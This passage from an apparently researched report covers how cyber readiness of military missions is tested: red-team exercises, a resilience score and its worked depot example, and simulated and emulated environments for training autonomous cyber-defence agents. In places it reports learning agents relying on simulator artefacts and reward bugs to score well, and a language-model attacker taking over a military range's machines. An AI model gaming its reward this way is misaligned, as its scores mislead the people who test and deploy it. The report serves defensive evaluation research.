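The minimum levels have to come from the commander, because nothing on the network shows how many parts the battalions need. They also affect how a defender should behave. If the minimum for issuing parts were 38 requests an hour, the defender could hardly disconnect anything without itself causing the mission to fail.

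Finally, the planners choose the attacks and conditions. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a presentation by a Pentagon official responsible for developmental cyber testing, works through an imaginary system that dispatches emergency vehicles. The system's missions are to provide communications, manage the fleet and manage emergency responses. Its main components are a central hub in the cloud, a gateway in each vehicle, and terminals for the staff.

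The analysts in this example list the ways into the system and score each from 1 to 5 on how feasible an attack is and how capable the likely attacker is. The terminals' USB ports score 1 for feasibility, because they have been switched off and filled with epoxy, and 4 for attacker capability. The companies that supply the gateways and terminals score 5 on both, so testers should give software updates from those suppliers far more attention than the USB ports.

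The analysts then trace each attack to a mission. If an intruder cuts off the navigation data between the gateway and the terminal, staff can't see where the vehicles are, and the fleet mission suffers. Standard rates this impact as high. The scores are expert judgements, and because the system is imaginary, the example can't show that the method finds the right weaknesses. The method does require the analysts to explain why each test matters to a mission.

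The conditions during a test matter as much as the attack. Standard's plan includes tests under different network conditions and loads to see whether the system still recovers in time. For the depot, this might mean repeating an attack at the busiest hour or over a slow satellite link, since a result from a quiet night with a fast connection would be little help in predicting either case.

### Compliance checks and developmental testing

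The cheapest way to assess a system is to check it against a list of security controls. Under the Pentagon's Risk Management Framework, assessors check whether the system has the required safeguards, such as access limits and activity logs, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Assessors can cover a very large number of systems this way. But they learn only that the depot keeps backups of its parts database, not whether its staff could restore one before the battalions run short of parts.

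Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building or changing a system. Standard describes its purpose as "ensuring the mission continues even if the system is compromised". The Pentagon's guidebook for this work, which reached its third version in June 2025, replaces an older six-phase process with repeated rounds of testing and fixing. A working group of engineers, testers, operators and intelligence specialists decides what to test first and revises its risk assessment as the design and the threat change.

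The guidance still leaves much of the measuring to each programme. The standard lists eight top-level requirements for the emergency system. One is to prevent unauthorised programs from running, which a tester can check by trying to run one and recording a pass or a fail. Another is to "maintain mission capability despite system compromises". Nobody can test that until someone specifies which capability, how much of it, and for how long.

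Before a major system enters full service, it usually goes through two further cyber tests. In a cooperative assessment, testers work with the system's owners to find weaknesses. In an adversarial assessment, a red team of human specialists plays the enemy and attacks the system while a military unit uses it. For example, the Navy planned both tests for an upgrade to its E-2D radar aircraft.

In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E assessed whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would face in combat. It rated six survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years it had rated only 30% of systems survivable, but 12 systems are too few to establish an improvement. DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations, and the limitations it found included networks and subsystems that were off limits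 to cyber testers.

A commander also can't plan much from a verdict of "survivable", because it doesn't show whether the depot would issue 35 or 21 parts an hour under attack.

### Red teams in major exercises

DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program comes closest to testing readiness directly. Congress ordered it in 2003, and it pays for red teams to attack while military headquarters and their forces practise their missions. The programme supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025, but only 16 assessed effects on missions during exercises, up from 15 in fiscal 2023. The other events in 2025 covered areas such as physical security, new technology and cooperative searches for weaknesses.

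An assessment often starts well before the exercise. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 report, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, describes campaigns in which a red team gets into the networks early and looks for weaknesses. Defenders practise against staged activity so that they can adjust their sensors, and leaders talk through their contingency plans. When the exercise begins, another red team takes over the access the first one gained.

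Specialists then translate what the red team achieved into an effect on the mission. For instance, if a red team showed that it could have deleted a parts database, the people running the exercise might tell the staff that deliveries had stopped for six hours. The staff would have to cope with the stoppage, although nobody had damaged the real database.

The 2023 assessments found that perimeter defences were effective at most commands, but that red teams who got past them generally succeeded, and the mission suffered. This is one of the better arguments for research on containment and recovery, because it suggests that commands were weakest after a break-in.

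In fiscal 2025, DOT&E observed that red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, but DOT&E also says the red teams need more resources, and weaker red teams would also succeed less often. A falling success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the red teams' skill stays the same.

Many of the other findings were about people and organisations. Assessors found gaps in how commands reported incidents, shared intelligence and deployed their cyber protection teams. Navy ships reported more of the red team's attacks after they received an embedded defence team and pre-planned responses. DOT&E welcomed the rise because it meant that crews were noticing attacks and passing the information on.

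#### Why exercises are hard to repeat

By 2023 the Pentagon's red teams had lost many of their experienced members, partly because private companies paid better, and DOT&E expected them to take many years to recover. Exercises also last only one or two weeks, whereas a determined intruder may prepare for months. In 2023, three red teams spent about six months imitating such an intruder across several theatres, in support of two linked exercises.

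Commanders also have good reason to limit the attacks. They need the exercise to train their staff, and a serious attack could spoil it or damage a network that real operations depend on. In 2025 they generally allowed only controlled, low-impact effects. The network that carries orders to nuclear forces is an extreme case, since it lacks the capacity to support operations and testing at the same time. DOT&E has been paying for a virtual copy of some of that network's older systems so that red teams can attack the copy instead.

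A second exercise would not repeat the first, even if money and risk were no obstacle. DOT&E recommends improvements after every assessment, and commands almost always do better the next time, which makes comparison difficult. If a command installs an autonomous defender between two exercises and loses fewer services in the second, the software may have helped, but the staff have also had a year's practice, the network has changed, and the red team may have different members. No command or military service had more than four of the 16 mission assessments in fiscal 2025, so there are too few trials to separate these causes.

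The detailed results are also classified, which protects the commands but keeps outside researchers from checking a simulator against the results. Some important systems have produced hardly any results. For example, DOT&E had too little data to evaluate the resilience of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations.

Test networks are an obvious way to get more trials. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's 2025 report, suggests using digital copies of the systems that cyber forces operate, so that the originals can stay in service. DOT&E also insists that testers check any model against physical tests. In fiscal 2025, it rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programmes had not set aside enough resources to validate their models.

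### Cuts to the test office

The gap between fielding and testing was already widening when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E in May 2025. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that the office would go from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Hegseth wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant work. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but would not necessarily affect safety.

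Sources give different figures for the size of the office before the cuts. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, lists authorised civilian posts that add up to 89. Members of Congress, in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), cite GAO for a figure of 126. Both sources give 30 afterwards.

The office has since regained some of its posts. GAO's table shows 45 in January 2026, and the cyber programme recovered more fully than most of the office.

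| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Rest of DOT&E | 79 | 25 | 36 |

These figures leave out much of the expertise behind the assessments, because DOT&E also relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that held its test data. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the institute had received notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for DOT&E. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, DOT&E's staff then had no access to the central data for about two months.

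The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight also fell, from 265 to 173, partly because the office merged entries for related programmes. Even so, GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some of it. Congress asked DOT&E to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office had missed the deadline and had not delivered the report by May 2026.

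The August 2026 letter states that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Those reports are among the few public records of how cyber readiness has changed from year to year.

Automated trials need fewer people for each run, so a smaller test office has more reason to want them, but it also has fewer people to check whether the test network is realistic.

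### Average performance and the minimum

Exercises mostly produce written findings, but researchers who want to compare two defenders need a number. Alexander Kott, the Army researcher who predicted in 2018 that agents would become the main cyber fighters, has worked on one with Igor Linkov and other colleagues. They track how well the mission is going over time, average this over the whole mission, and divide by normal performance. If the mission lasts T hours, P(t) is its performance at time t, and P₀ is its normal performance, then the resilience score R is:

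R = (1 / (T × P₀)) × ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt

The integral is the area under a graph of performance against time. A mission that runs normally throughout scores 1, and one that achieves nothing scores 0. If normal performance varies during the day, researchers can run the same mission without an attack and divide by that run's average performance instead.

Suppose the depot normally completes 40 parts requests an hour, or 480 in a 12-hour mission. In run A, an intruder disrupts the parts database at hour 2, and performance falls to 40% of normal, or 16 requests an hour. Performance then recovers linearly and is back to normal by hour 8. Over those six hours the depot averages 70% of its normal rate and completes 72 fewer requests than usual. Its total is 408 out of 480, so the score is 0.85.

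In run B, the defender detects the intruder early and isolates part of the network. The isolation itself slows the clerks, and performance stays at 70% for three hours before returning to normal. The depot completes 444 requests, 36 fewer than usual, for a score of 0.925.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience score | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| Requests completed out of 480 | 408 | 444 |
| Lowest performance | 40% | 70% |
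| Time below 50% | 1 hour | None |
| Time below normal | 6 hours | 3 hours |

The formula treats harm from the defender and harm from the intruder in the same way. This is right for a measure of readiness, since missing parts make a battalion less ready no matter who stopped them. A score based only on the number of infected machines would miss the harm caused by the isolation in run B.

But a mission can fail even when its average is high. The commander set a minimum of 20 requests an hour, or 50% of normal, at all times. In run A the depot stays below that level from hour 2 to hour 3, so the mission fails even though its average of 0.85 looks good. Run B passes because it never falls below the minimum.

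The choice of measure also changes what a defender should do. Suppose an alert appears and the defender can either isolate the network, as in run B, or wait. Isolation scores 0.925 whether the alert is real or false. Waiting scores 1 if the alert is false and 0.85 if it is real. To get the best average score, the defender should therefore isolate only when the probability of a real attack is above 50%. But only waiting can break the commander's minimum, and it does so whenever the attack is real. A commander who treats the minimum as absolute would want the defender to isolate on much weaker evidence.

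Mission length also affects the score. If the disruption in run A happened during a 24-hour mission, the depot would score 0.925, the same as run B, although it would still spend an hour below the minimum. Researchers can compare scores only between missions of the same length, and they should report the lowest performance and the time below the minimum alongside the average.

If a mission has several functions, researchers also have to decide how to combine their scores. An average can be misleading. If orders arrive normally but the depot can't issue any parts, the average is 50% even though no parts leave the building. It is safer to set a minimum for each function and count the mission as failed if any function falls below its minimum. Researchers can also add different kinds of harm together in a cost function, as a Swedish trial described later did, but then someone has to decide how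 many late orders are as bad as one stolen file.

### What a network trial leaves out

A trial on a test network can measure some things better than an exercise can. Green agents can send the same parts requests in every run, and the test software can record how many succeed and how long each one takes. Because the researchers control the red agent, they also know which machines it held and when. They can work out how long the defender took to notice an intrusion, how often it acted on a false alert, and how many requests failed because of each mistake. In an exercise, assessors have to piece much of this together afterwards.

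The researchers need to check that the answers are correct as well as quick. If an intruder has changed the stock figures, the database may respond instantly with false numbers that lead to a truck being sent for parts that don't exist. Counting every reply as a success would give that run a perfect score.

The biggest omission is the crew. Experienced clerks might switch to paper and radio when the database fails and keep issuing a third of the usual parts, while the test network would show zero. Less experienced clerks might issue fewer parts than the test network would show, for example if they stopped trusting the database after it came back. A trial can therefore overstate or understate the depot's readiness, and the network data alone aren't enough to tell which. DOT&E relies partly on surveys to assess users' workload, fatigue and frustration, because there is often no other way to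 do so.

Mission readiness also depends on supplies and command decisions, which are outside the network. Clerks may be able to order parts when the warehouse is empty. A commander may also save a mission despite network problems. In run A, the depot's commander could postpone a convoy by an hour until the database recovered, or give the few available parts to the battalion that needs them most. The outcome might be worse if the commander heard about the attack too late, which the reporting gaps in DOT&E's exercises suggest could happen.

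Simulated networks also leave out some of the routes into the real ones. A simulation of office computers and servers does not include locked doors or radio receivers unless someone adds them. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E sponsored nine assessments of physical security at military sites, and at several sites the teams found weaknesses that would have let an intruder reach the computers. In 2023, DOT&E found that fairly simple cyber attacks by radio had caused critical disruption to missions.

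Wargames can cover part of what is missing. DOT&E developed one about cyber attacks in which leaders practise making decisions under conditions that exercises rarely allow. The Pentagon's cyber defence command used the results to revise its decision guides and identify gaps in its training. Such games could also use results from a test network. If repeated trials showed that a certain attack usually cut the supply of parts to 40%, the organisers could give that figure to a real depot crew and see how they responded, without putting an attacker on the live network.

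## Building a test environment that can be reset and repeated

Researchers have to run an attack many times from the same starting point to find out how often it would cut the depot's supply of parts to 40%. They can't do that to a working depot, so they build a stand-in for its network.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's performance in training and on a real network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the test environment and the real network, including its users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when researchers translate the network into the numbers an agent sees, the actions it can choose and the reward it receives. The paper draws on a November 2025 workshop for 25 specialists from universities, companies and government.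 Its advice is expert judgement based on their practical experience rather than new experiments.

### Describing the real network

Hicks and colleagues advise builders to describe the problem before they choose any software. For the depot, the planners have already listed the mission-essential functions, the machines that support them and the attacks to expect. The builders still have to specify how the machines connect and what the defender may change. AInception, a European defence project, also treats this description as a separate task. The project sets out a military context to keep its tools and data realistic, according to *AInception scenario and storylines*, a report from Norway's defence research establishment (FFI).

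The builders also need to write down what they don't know. The depot may have gained a few laptops since anyone last drew the network map. Nobody knows which attacker will come, or how often the alert software will wrongly flag a clerk's work as an intrusion. Ranges, such as 8 to 15 office computers and 1 to 10 false alerts a day, are better than single guesses. Researchers later vary the settings within these ranges between trials.

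### Starting with the smallest useful problem

A full copy of the depot is a bad first test environment because, if an agent trained on it does badly, the cause could be the training method, the reward, a programming error or the size of the network. Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a "minimum viable problem", which keeps only the decision and its causes.

For the depot, three machines might be enough (a clerk's computer, the login server and the parts database), and payroll and the printers can be added later. The environment still has to include false alerts, because without them the defender should rebuild a machine at every alert. The clerks' requests also have to be included so that a rebuild interrupts someone's work.

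A very simple simulator is enough for some research. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* compares ways of rewarding a defender in Yawning Titan, a British simulator. The machines form a line, and the attacker always enters at the same point, follows a fixed strategy and never fails. In the basic version, the defender can only scan the network or restore a machine. The researchers chose this set-up to reduce random variation and programming errors, either of which could hide a difference between two rewards. The results can't show how well an agent would protect a depot, which the study didn't set out to measure.

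Yawning Titan's simplicity becomes a problem when the aim is a defender that someone might deploy. In *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents*, Drašar, Ruman and colleagues consider it unsuitable for developing complete defenders because it represents little about a machine beyond whether the attacker controls it. They suggest that a simulator should be as detailed as the agent's actions. For example, it needs to represent individual files if the agent can delete them, but not if the agent can only restore whole machines.

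More detail doesn't always make a simulator better. Hicks and colleagues are wary of moderately detailed custom simulators, which can be complicated to build and still fail to behave like a real network.

### Simulation, emulation or both

A simulator represents an action as a change to a table. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) describes the environment behind the CAGE challenges, in which every simulated action has preconditions and effects. For instance, the defender might need administrator access to rebuild the depot's database server. Rebuilding it would remove the intruder's control and take the database offline for five turns. The program checks the precondition, updates the table and shows the agent whatever part of the result it is allowed to see.

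In an emulator, the same action is a command to a virtual machine. It can fail for reasons that nobody thought to write into a simulator, such as a full disk or a service that doesn't restart. These failures are much of what makes emulation informative, but emulation is slow. If an episode takes a tenth of a second in simulation and 30 minutes in emulation, training an agent for 100,000 episodes would take under three hours in the simulator. It would take almost six years on one emulated network, or about three weeks on 100 networks running in parallel.

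Researchers often want to train in simulation and test in emulation. CybORG's original design used one scenario file for both, which listed the machines, their connections and the actions open to each agent. CybORG's developers defined every action twice, as a change to the simulator's table and as a real command to run in the emulator. The emulator built the network from virtual machines on Amazon's cloud service.

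Outside researchers can no longer rely on CybORG's emulator. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the public version contains only the simulator, and that the developers have confirmed they stopped work on the emulator. High scores in the CAGE challenges therefore come from simulation.

*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes CyGIL, which works in the opposite direction. It starts with an emulated network and automatically generates a matching simulator, so nobody has to write one by hand. However, the simulator may be unreliable in situations that rarely came up in the emulator.

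Teams have good reason to look for an existing environment before building their own. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) estimates that a new environment may take a year or more to build, even one too unrealistic to produce agents for a real network. But Hicks and colleagues expect any well-specified problem to need a lot of customisation, so reusing an environment saves only part of the work.

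### Adding users and attackers

An agent trained on a network without users can learn to disconnect the parts database at the first alert, because the outage affects no users. Green agents, which simulate users, therefore have to detect when a service fails, as well as use it and occasionally set off false alerts.

The simplest green agents follow a script, which makes them easy to control but repetitive. Researchers can make them more realistic by fitting their behaviour to records of a real network, if the unit will release any. Language models can generate varied behaviour without such records, but it is then harder to show that real clerks behave that way. Drašar and colleagues also include events outside anyone's control, which they call "the Fates". A failed disk would be an example. Without such events, a defender might learn to treat every outage as an attack.

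Attackers in these environments have often been too predictable. A red agent with one fixed strategy is useful early on because it makes errors easier to find, but the defender may learn to counter that strategy instead of learning to defend the network. Miles, Farmer and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* that this happened in the British ARCD programme. The hand-written attackers also needed more work whenever the network changed.

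One ARCD project, Odin, trained an attacker through reinforcement learning. Security staff at a national telecoms company helped to develop its strategies, such as reaching a target quickly or staying hidden. At first the attacker got stuck repeating a single action, so the team adjusted the training. It then learned to reach its target on a network of ten machines in fewer steps and with fewer invalid actions. The attacker is still far simpler than a real intruder, but a learned attacker can practise on a new network without anyone rewriting a script.

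Hicks and colleagues would go further and train attackers and defenders against each other, so that each has to respond to the other's improvements. This makes scores harder to interpret, since a defender's score can rise because its opponent got worse. Researchers can deal with this by saving copies of the attacker at several stages of training and testing every defender against the same copies.

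### Checking the model against real software

A simulator can be validated by running the same actions in it and on real software, then comparing the results. Hicks and colleagues want researchers to check whether each action is possible, how it changes the network, what the defender observes and what reward follows. If a rebuild takes five minutes in the depot's simulator and an hour on a virtual machine, a defender trained in the simulator will rebuild too readily.

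In CybORG's first experiment, Standen and colleagues trained 21 attacking agents in simulation, on a small network with two target machines. All of them learned to reach the goal, but when each agent was run ten times in the emulator, they succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs (66%).

The average doesn't show the most useful result, which is that almost half of the agents succeeded every time while four never did. Those four account for 40 of the 71 failures, which chance would have spread more evenly. Standen and colleagues took the consistent failures as a sign of flaws in the simulation. In one case, the agent left out a step needed to get past a firewall, probably because it had learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's output that the emulator didn't produce. An agent can rely on a simulator artefact like this and still score highly in training.

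Programming errors can do similar harm. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes several in the version of CybORG used for CAGE 2. Only certain kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, so an agent could score well by neglecting break-ins that carried no penalty. On some machines, the defender's observations often failed to show an intrusion, and the software identified one type of decoy as another. Emerson and colleagues think the errors probably influenced the strategies that defenders learned, which makes small differences between CAGE 2 scores hard to trust.

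The corrected toolkit, CybORG++, contains a repaired version of CybORG and a lightweight rewrite called MiniCAGE. To check the rewrite, its developers paired each of three scripted defenders with each of two scripted attackers and ran each pair for 500 episodes. The total rewards in MiniCAGE and CybORG matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the two simulators agree for those six pairings, but a learned defender might find a difference that the scripts never reached. The test also can't show that either simulator behaves like a real network, because it only compares them with each other.

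ARCD tried the harder comparison by moving an agent out of the simulator in which it was trained. *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025), by the British defence company QinetiQ, describes how the company evaluated agents that other firms had trained. The agents learned in a simulator called PrimAITE, and QinetiQ then tested the best one in PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and physical hardware. Both environments represented a military communication network with several kinds of user and two types of attacker. The transfer exposed differences in how the two were set up. Hicks and colleagues cite James Short, a QinetiQ engineer, who reported some success with the transfer after significant engineering effort.

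### What makes a trial repeatable

A trial is repeatable if another team can start from the same state, apply the same conditions and find out exactly what happened. Five things make this possible.

- **Snapshots.** A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine, which researchers restore after each trial. It removes the intruder, the damage and the defender's own changes. They have to restore every machine, because a log server left over from the last trial could reveal the next attack.
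- **Recorded random seeds.** A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. CybORG picks new random values for some details at each reset, so a team that doesn't record the seed can't recreate the trial.
- **Versioned scenarios.** The team gives each scenario file a version number and keeps the old ones, along with the versions of the agents and the environment. A score from before a bug fix isn't comparable with one from after it.
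- **Logged ground truth.** The environment records which machines the intruder really controlled and when. The defender must never see this log.
- **Controlled variation.** Researchers change one thing at a time, such as the number of clerks, and keep the rest the same.

If the attacker and the clerks draw random numbers from the same sequence, an extra step by the attacker uses up a number and changes what every clerk does afterwards. Giving each agent its own seeded sequence avoids this, so the clerks plan the same requests before and after a software update, even if the attack takes a different course.

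Two runs in an emulator can differ even with the same random seed, because real operating systems run many processes at once and deliver network messages at slightly different times. A language model adds more variation, especially if its supplier updates it between trials. Teams can reproduce the starting conditions but not every event, so they have to run each trial several times.

#### Repeating one condition and sampling many

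Researchers can repeat runs under identical conditions to measure how much the result varies by chance and to compare two versions of the software fairly. These runs don't test how the software would perform on a busier day or against a different attacker, so researchers also have to sample many conditions from the ranges they wrote down at the start.

Suppose the share of parts requests that the depot completes has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between conditions, and 5 points between runs under the same condition. If researchers pick K conditions at random and run each one n times, the typical error in their estimate of the depot's overall average is:

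error = √(10² / K + 5² / (K × n))

| How researchers use 100 runs | Typical error in the overall average |
|---|---|
| 1 condition, 100 times | 10.0 points |
| 20 conditions, 5 times each | 2.3 points |
| 100 conditions, once each | 1.1 points |

If researchers run one condition 100 times, they know its average to within about half a point but very little about the depot in general. Running 100 different conditions once each gives them the best overall average, but if the depot fails in one of those runs, they can't tell whether it was unlucky or always fails under that condition.

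To judge readiness, the commander needs to know how the depot copes with the range of days it might face, and whether a failure on the busiest day would happen every time. A sensible plan is to sample a wide range of conditions first, then repeat the worst ones.

### The Thales gym

A gym from the defence company Thales applies many of these ideas. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulated network in several layers.

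The lowest layer uses Kathará, a program that builds networks out of containers. A container is an isolated package of software that shares its host's operating system, so it needs fewer resources than a virtual machine. Each container emulates one device, such as a router or a file server. The whole emulation runs inside its own virtual layer, so researchers can run several scenarios at the same time without interference.

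Researchers use a management system above the network to start and stop emulations and to operate single machines by hand. Thales intends future learning agents to connect there too. So far the company has published results only for a detector, which classifies traffic and takes no action, so it has not yet shown that the gym can test a defender that repairs a network.

The example network resembles a small office. Its outer part has five ordinary users and two machines that the attacker already controls, and its inner part holds a file server, web services and the server that looks up network addresses. Firewalls separate the inner part from a simulated internet.

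#### Scripted users called Droids

The simulated users are scripts called Droids, which Thales assembles from three kinds of job. A primitive job performs one action, such as opening a web page. A stochastic job adds randomness, such as a varying delay before the next action. A composite job runs other jobs one after another or at the same time. For example, a simulated clerk could browse the web while occasionally fetching a file from the server.

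Each user has a settings file that controls their activity level, their mix of web and file traffic, and how much their timing varies. The attacker uses the same building blocks to act slowly among the normal traffic. If attackers and users ran on different software, a detector might learn to recognise the software rather than the attack.

#### Two routes for the data

The gym extracts measurements from its traffic immediately, for live displays and eventually for agents that need to react. It also stores all the traffic for analysis after the run, so researchers can try a new set of measurements without repeating hours of emulation.

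The gym also labels the traffic automatically. Hidden marks in the web messages show which messages belong to the attack and to which stage of it. If one connection contains messages with different labels, the whole connection gets the most serious label. Automatic labelling saves people from sorting tens of thousands of connections by hand, but the marks must not affect what the detector sees, because a mark that makes a message even slightly longer could reveal the attacker.

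Hürten and colleagues used the gym to produce four versions of one scenario.

| Version | What changed | Share of malicious connections |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three hours, with delays set to produce more attack traffic | 9.2% |
| Realistic timing | Longer, more natural delays | 1.5% |
| Longer run | Five hours instead of three | 9.3% |
| Address lookups | A flood of harmless lookups | 1.1% |

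About 216,000 of the 238,000 connections were lookups by web browsers trying to send usage data to an outside service whose address the internal server couldn't find. The detector trained on the baseline did far worse on this version. A hand-built simulator would probably have left out this routine browser behaviour.

### How the main environments compare

Because no environment is best at everything, Dstl's ARCD programme supported four at different levels of detail. Yawning Titan was for quick experiments, PrimAITE for more detailed training, Imaginary Yak for emulation, and PalisAIDE for the most realistic tests. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States built another environment, Cyberwheel, after trying to extend the CAGE 2 version of CybORG, whose network was hard to change. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) built NASimEmu for attacking agents that have to cope with unfamiliar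 networks.

| Environment | Fidelity | Speed | What researchers can change | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan | Low: an abstract graph of machines | Fast | Layout, types of machine, actions, rewards | Open source |
| CybORG, CAGE 2 version | Medium: simulated services and break-ins | Slower than its rewrite | Little of the network layout | Simulator only |
| CybORG++ | Same as CAGE 2, with corrections | MiniCAGE is up to about 950 times faster than CybORG | Attackers can also learn; the network stays the same | Open source |
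| PrimAITE | Medium: ports, traffic load, operating systems, services | Fast enough for training | Network, plus user and attacker activity on each machine | Open source |
| Cyberwheel | Simulation with realistic alerts, plus emulation | Fast in simulation | Almost everything, through text files | Open source |
| NASimEmu | Simulation and emulation with one interface | Fast in simulation | Network scenarios | Open source |
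| Imaginary Yak | High: containers and virtual machines | Slow | Few public details | Closed |
| PalisAIDE | Highest of the ARCD four: virtual machines and hardware | Slow | Few public details | Few public details |
| Thales gym | High: real software in containers | Hours per run | Network, user profiles, timing | Uses open tools; no release announced |

MiniCAGE gets most of its speed from running many networks at once. Emerson and colleagues measured a speedup of about 15 times at the smallest scale they tried and about 950 times with 100 networks in parallel. A researcher who can run only one network at a time would see a much smaller speedup.

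PrimAITE has the broadest reported use in defence research. More than 20 projects, some of them abroad, were already using it when QinetiQ and Dstl released it as open source in February 2024. The release lets outsiders examine the simulator in which the ARCD agents trained, but they can't easily repeat the more realistic tests that followed.

Cyberwheel comes closest to covering the whole path from training to realistic testing. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) describes a converter that turns a simulated scenario into an emulated one on Firewheel, a testbed designed for repeatable experiments, but lists transferring trained agents to the emulator as future work. By January 2026, Lazer and colleagues had described agents that were trained in Cyberwheel's simulator and evaluated in virtualised networks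 with the same configuration. They caution that the results still depend on particular scenarios and assumptions about detectors.

Cyberwheel would be a reasonable starting point for a readiness test of the depot, because researchers can change the simulated network and move to emulation later. Yawning Titan or MiniCAGE would be better for comparing training methods. The final tests should run on something like PalisAIDE, with the depot's own software and equipment.

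### Generated and changing ranges

Building each network by hand limits how many conditions researchers can sample. Most ARCD projects had used no more than five networks or attackers, and their agents learned the peculiarities of those. To get more variety, one project had GPT-4 generate 80 synthetic networks. Security specialists reviewed them for realism, and the researchers used 60 for training and kept 20 for evaluation. Cyberwheel uses an ordinary program to generate networks of different sizes.

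Generated networks can all omit the same things. A language model may produce eighty well-organised office networks without ever including a neglected old server that staff are afraid to switch off. Specialists can reject an implausible network, but they are less likely to notice that a whole type is missing. Adding a few networks modelled on real units would help.

A cyber range is an isolated, usually emulated facility for exercises and tests. In most ranges, nothing changes unless the participant acts. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) argue that such static ranges are becoming too easy for AI attackers. Their language-model attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its objectives across several undefended ranges. In a military intelligence scenario, it took over all 16 machines.

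The researchers then put language-model defenders into the same ranges to strengthen machines and respond to intrusions during the attack. The attacker's success fell to between 0% and 55%, and in the military scenario the attacker took over no machines. In a business network, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the idea because they work for companies that sell cyber ranges and security models. But they made the right comparison by testing the same networks with and without a defender.

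A range with an active defender is more realistic than a static one, and it should stay difficult as models improve, because the attacker and the defender can both use the better model. It is also harder to repeat a test, because the agents act differently in every run and replacing either model changes the test. If the attacker succeeds less often next year, the cause could be a better defender or a worse attacker. Research teams can keep a few static scenarios unchanged to compare results over time, and use ranges with active defenders to look for new weaknesses. When they find one, they can save the attacker's commands and replay them against a restored network, although a replay can't adapt if the defender does something new.

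## Specifying what the defender sees, does and is rewarded for

A defender trained on a faithful copy of the depot's network can still learn the wrong behaviour, because it never deals with the network directly. It receives a list of numbers, picks from a list of actions and receives a score. Researchers design all three, and their choices create the modelling gap, the part of the sim-to-real gap that better emulation can't close. Hicks and colleagues consider this gap a bigger obstacle than the training algorithms.

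### Network defence as a decision problem

The usual formulation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, so earlier history adds nothing. "Partially observable" means that the agent can't see the whole state. Hicks and colleagues write a POMDP as seven parts:

(S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ)

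The table applies them to the smallest version of the depot, which has a clerk's computer, a login server and a parts database. The probabilities are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the depot |
|---|---|---|
| S | All possible states | Each machine is clean or compromised, which gives 8 states |
| A | All actions open to the defender | Wait, inspect one machine, or restore one machine: 7 actions |
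| P | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action | If the intruder holds the clerk's computer and the defender waits, the login server falls next turn with probability 0.3 |
| R | The possible rewards | For example, −2 for a compromised machine |
| Ω | All possible observations | An alert or no alert from each machine: 8 observations |
| O | The probability of each observation, given the state and action | A compromised machine raises an alert with probability 0.8, a clean one with probability 0.05 |
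| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 0.99 |

The intruder and the clerk have no symbols of their own because P includes their behaviour. An attacker with a different strategy therefore changes the problem, and the old solution may no longer work well.

The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + … = Σ_{k=0}^{∞} γᵏ r_{t+k+1}

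Here t is the current turn, r_{t+1} is the reward that follows the next action, and k counts the turns after that. A policy π assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent has observed. The best policy has the highest expected return.

### Observations

A simulator stores the true state of every machine, so a programmer can easily copy it into the agent's observations. Participants in the workshop behind Hicks and colleagues' paper called such observations "magic". A flag marking the parts database as compromised would make training quick, but no monitoring tool at the real depot could supply it. Observations should come from alerts, logs and monitoring tools, with their usual errors and delays. It is also a mistake to give the agent too little information. A single bit per machine leaves out details that any analyst could look up, such as which program triggered the alert.

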